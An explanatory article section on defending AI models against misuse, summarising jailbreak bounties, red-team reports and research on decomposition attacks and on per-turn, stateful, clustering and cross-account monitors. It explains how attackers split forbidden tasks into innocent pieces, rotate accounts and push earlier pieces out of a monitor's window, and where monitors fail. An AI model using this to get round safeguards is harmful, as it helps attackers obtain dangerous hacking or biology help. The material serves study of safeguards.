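OpenAI also used two stages in 2025, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checked whether a conversation was about a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier that needed more compute then examined the conversation. A subject filter may miss a reconstruction attack if the scattered pieces no longer look like biology. Anthropic's first stage originally looked for jailbreak attempts, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the first-stage probe sends anything related to cybersecurity to the second stage.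 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards gave mixed results. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, and participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on single tasks. But they couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and they attacked a similar system built around Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole task. Anthropic says preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop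 them before anyone uses them widely.

The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware from a model with these safeguards. It reported that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of the attack once enough pieces had appeared together. An exchange classifier should behave this way, but this is one firm's observation on one task.

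Anthropic reports no "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than reporting no universal jailbreak. The company's draft severity scale adds up how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A broad jailbreak known only to a trusted tester therefore scores lower than it would if it were public.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which was permitted work. The other ten were essentially decomposition attacks, in which the testers split a hacking task into requests that were each defensive or educational and never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Four of the ten produced a working attack, but in each case a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

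## What if the pieces are spread over turns, conversations or accounts?

Spreading a task over several requests makes it harder to detect, and how much harder depends on which requests the defender can connect. Maya could put one piece of her question in each message of a single chat. This is still a reconstruction attack, because the chatbot can join the pieces. If she opens a new chat for each piece, the chatbot normally has no record of the others. She then has to ask questions that make sense alone and combine the answers herself, which makes it a decomposition attack. A chatbot that remembers earlier chats might join the pieces for her, and a classifier would then need access to the same memories.

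### Turns of one conversation

An exchange classifier receives every turn of a conversation, so it has all the pieces. It still has to detect the build-up in time, without blocking conversations that only start the same way.

Reading the whole history also takes a lot of computation. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) calculate that 24 messages of 256 tokens require nearly 38 million comparisons between tokens in each layer of a standard model. Their classifier instead condenses each message separately, compares the summaries, and looks back at individual words where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92% of the jailbreaks, and 96% of its flags were correct. But the team scored complete conversations, so these figures don't show how early the classifier would have raised an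 alarm. The classifier also keeps only the latest 24 messages, and an attacker could place a piece before those.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured the timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and ran 17 monitor set-ups on them. Some transcripts contain instructions planted in emails or other tool results, but the relevant ones here come from 582 harmful goals, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and a similar number of harmless task sequences.

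For each harmful transcript they marked a "harm window". It opens at message $E$, where the agent first commits to doing anything harmful, and closes at message $O_{\text{exec}}$, where it carries out the overall goal. If $t^*$ is the monitor's first flag, the monitor gets credit only when

$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}.$$

At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted the agent before it had done anything wrong, and the theft had already happened by message 71.

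The usual measure ignores timing. AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are results on the divided tasks for four monitors built from Google's Gemma 4, with at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged:

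| What the monitor scores | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The tasks so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another model call picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared at all.

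An early flag still stops the attack, so the last column understates how much protection these monitors give. But people often take the same preparatory steps for good reasons. Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and most models still flagged 28% to 48% of them. A monitor that flags 10% of harmless transcripts could not block live traffic automatically, since that rate is far above the roughly 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. It might be usable for choosing which transcripts to examine further.

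The timing figures are rough. The team chose thresholds on the same data it used to report results, and setting them on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags on divided tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models marked where each window opened. On the 40 transcripts labelled twice, the two labels were identical in 67.5% of cases.

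Testing on synthetic harmless conversations can also make a detector look much better than it is. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that measures how a user's messages would change the guarded model's weights if it were trained to comply. Its AUC was 0.98 with synthetic harmless examples and 0.76 with real chats from WildChat. A threshold set on the synthetic chats wrongly flagged over 90% of the real ones. Giving the detector more turns at once made it worse on real chats, apparently because the harmless turns diluted the signal. It never receives the model's replies, so an exchange classifier may not share the weakness, but anyone testing one should use real conversations.

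The guarded model can also do the judging itself. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to review the conversation before every reply. It lists signs of manipulation, writes out a harmless and a harmful reading of what the user wants, and gives a risk score that determines whether it answers, answers cautiously or refuses. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the model still answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. This avoids pairing a strong model with a weaker classifier, because the model that joins the pieces also judges them. It would still need other defences around it, because some attacks succeeded.

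### Separate conversations by one user

When an attacker spreads a request over several conversations, a classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss the connection between the pieces. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones.

To test such monitors, Brown and colleagues needed questions that an attacker could not answer without the guarded model. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five tries. About 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 questions on biology, plus a smaller set on cybersecurity.

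Decomposition worked well on the biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best conventional jailbreak. A much weaker model got 50.6% right when given GPT-5's answers to harmless-looking sub-questions. The sample of fifty multiple-choice questions is small, but the gap is large.

Detectors that read one prompt at a time had difficulty distinguishing whether a sub-question was derived from a refused question or a permitted one. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on this task, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

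An attacker can defeat a monitor that sees only a user's most recent prompts by asking enough harmless questions to push the earlier pieces out of view. Brown and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and gave those to a larger model. This raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86.

The stateful monitor was still far from accurate enough to block users automatically. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the monitor was set to catch 90% of the attacks, 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when it scored prompts one at a time. (The paper lists "false positive rates" above 80% for the stateful monitor, but these appear to be the share of flags that were wrong rather than the share of harmless users flagged, because they always equal one minus the share of correct flags.) The stateful monitor's precision held up when harmful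 prompts became much rarer, while the precision of single-prompt scoring fell to almost nothing.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts works only if the pieces look at least slightly more suspicious than a user's other questions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, instead look for pieces that belong together. Such pieces can be hard to find. Our library reader's questions about the inheritance and about the sequel have little in common on the surface, so an ordinary search for text similar to the first would mostly return other questions about wills.

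The team trained a small model $f$ to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries serving the same hidden aim end up close together. For a new query $q$, the system searches a bank $\mathcal{B}$ of past queries for the $K$ closest, and a second model $G$ judges them all together:

$$\mathcal{N}_K(q) = \operatorname{TopK}_{q_j \in \mathcal{B}} \cos\big(f(q), f(q_j)\big), \qquad \hat{y} = G\big(q, \mathcal{N}_K(q)\big).$$

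The search's ten closest matches included 76.6% of the other queries with the same aim, or 64.9% after the team reworded the queries. The best general-purpose search model, more than 25 times larger, found 71.9% before the rewording and 58.8% after.

Retrieving more queries helped the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, a lot. It recognised 49.5% of the harmful cases with one retrieved query and 76.5% with five. With five, 91% of its flags were correct. Giving it five queries known to share the aim raised its recall only to 77.5%, so its main remaining weakness was in judging the queries together. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries, the model flagged about 7% of the harmless ones when it had five retrieved queries.

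The search also became less accurate when many queries looked alike. In a bank of 50,000 real chatbot queries, the top match had the right aim 95.7% of the time. That rate fell to 77.2% after the team added five similar-looking queries with different aims for each query tested. Liao and colleagues present the system as a way to choose cases for review, which seems the right use for it.

### Many accounts, linked by content

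An attacker who uses several accounts defeats a monitor that keeps a separate record for each. The defender can instead search all traffic for requests that belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the 2025 benchmark, tries this approach.

An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system adds it to a cluster of similar requests from any account. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form an attack. The system compares each request with a summary of each cluster rather than with every earlier request, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

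The monitor caught divided hacking tasks about 30% earlier than a monitor that read each conversation separately. After two months of red-teaming, Brown and colleagues found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. For the same reason, it might catch people developing reconstruction attacks.

But its advantage narrowed as the team added more harmless traffic. That traffic came from coding agents and web chats whose users mostly weren't asking for what the attacker needed. Clustering becomes much less useful when many harmless users make the same requests.

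### When nothing links the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved a limit for this case. Suppose three accounts each ask the library's chatbot one question about the novel. The accounts could belong to three curious readers, or to one reader who puts the answers together at home. The questions, times and account details are the same in both cases.

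Let $O$ be everything the library can observe. A rule that uses $O$ to decide what to block, even a randomized one, behaves the same way in both worlds because $O$ has the same distribution in each. But somebody works out the murderer only in the second world. The proof also covers anything the service computes from the traffic, such as classifier scores, draft answers and the guarded model's activations, so a better exchange classifier or probe can't reveal who is pooling the answers.

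The library could still refuse one of the three questions to everybody. The proof puts a price on this. For each forbidden task, let $d_h$ be the number of harmless requests for whichever necessary piece harmless users want least, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers over all tasks. If attackers get one try and their requests look just like the harmless ones, a defender willing to block $B$ harmless requests can reduce the success rate on the least protected task to no lower than

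$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

In the team's data, stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 ($D$) of the 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, or 17.5%. Blocking only 1% of those requests, about 114, would leave an attack success rate of 94%.

The defender does much better if harmless users keep recognisable accounts and attackers arrive on new ones. Blocking newcomers who ask for a necessary piece then stops every first attempt, at a cost of about 0.8% of the harmless requests. But attackers can try again. If the best way of asking for piece $i$ gets through with probability $r_i^*$, an attacker with $R$ independent tries per piece succeeds with probability

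$$V_R = \prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i^*)^R\right].$$

If an attacker needs four pieces and each try at a piece has a 30% chance of success, the chance of getting all four is less than 1% with one try per piece and 89% with ten tries per piece. The attacker also learns from each block what works, without the defender learning whether the blocked user was an attacker or harmless.

Sun and colleagues then tested real defences on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused when given each task whole. A local model that no longer refused requests could not complete the tasks alone, but it could split them into pieces that the guarded model would answer. The researchers matched each of the 365 pieces with at least ten harmless requests for the same functionality in an innocent setting. A defence could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

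None of the ten policies stayed within both caps and stopped the attacks. One of the ten was simply no defence, and another had an exact list of which piece each request supplied, which no real service would have. The defences included an adaptation of the clustering monitor and *TwinGate* (2026), a system for untraceable traffic that two of the same researchers had helped to build. These are some of the results when attackers got one try:

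| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% (over the cap) |
| Exact list of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% (over the cap) |

Most of the defences distinguished requests for a relevant piece from unrelated traffic, but failed because they could not identify which of those requests came from the attacker. The policy with the exact list also failed completely when it kept a separate record for each account, because the attacker used a new account for every piece.

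The 1% cap matters a lot. If one harmless request in 1,000 matched a piece of a forbidden task, blocking 22.3% of those would affect only about 0.02% of all harmless traffic. An operator might accept that to guard against weapons of mass destruction, as Anthropic accepted blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. But the blocks would fall on a small group of people, many of them probably professionals in the field, and a real service would block more of them because it has no exact list.

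The defences also did better when few harmless users wanted the same things. With one matched request per attack request, attackers facing the running-summary policy succeeded on 40% of unfamiliar tasks on the first try and 84% within five tries. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common matched requests are in real traffic. The tasks were synthetic, and the harmless requests came from a generator. The experiment shows how these defences fail under the team's assumptions, but not how often attackers could meet those assumptions in practice.

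### Ways out, and what they cost

The proof assumes that attackers can get new identities that the service cannot link to each other, and that the service has no control over what happens to its answers. An operator can try to make either assumption false.

A provider could link accounts by payment details or verified identity. Brown and colleagues suggest checks like those banks make on new customers, and say that switching between accounts may itself leave a detectable pattern. Anthropic has already banned the accounts behind one spying campaign that divided its work into innocent-looking requests, so at least some serious attackers can be traced.

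The provider could also charge for new accounts or limit how fast people create them. A fee would fall mostly on attackers, who would pay again for every retry, since a harmless user would pay only once. In the example with four pieces and a 30% chance per try, an attacker who opened a new account for each try would need about 13 accounts on average. At $20 each, they would cost under $300 in total, so a small fee would deter casual misuse but do little to stop a well-funded group.

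Both measures also burden people who aren't attackers. Identity checks exclude people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, and fees exclude people who can't pay. Linking conversations requires keeping and searching them. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems, and warn that a monitor may mistake somebody's unrelated old questions for parts of a harmful plan. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove that they hold only one account without giving their names. These would reduce the loss of privacy, but somebody would still have to issue them and decide who qualifies.

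Operators can also control how people use the answers. For example, they could let an agent run code only inside their sandbox, or use sensitive tools only for an approved purpose. They can then observe or restrict the step where the pieces are combined. This suits agents better than chatbots, because chatbot users can copy any answer and use it elsewhere.

The operator could refuse a few essential pieces to the general public and provide them to verified professionals, which seems more attractive than identifying everybody. Most users would stay anonymous and lose little, although professionals would have to give up some privacy, and the operator would have to know which pieces are essential. An attacker could still take a refused question to another company's model. To notice that, the companies would have to share records of what their users ask, which would reduce privacy much more.
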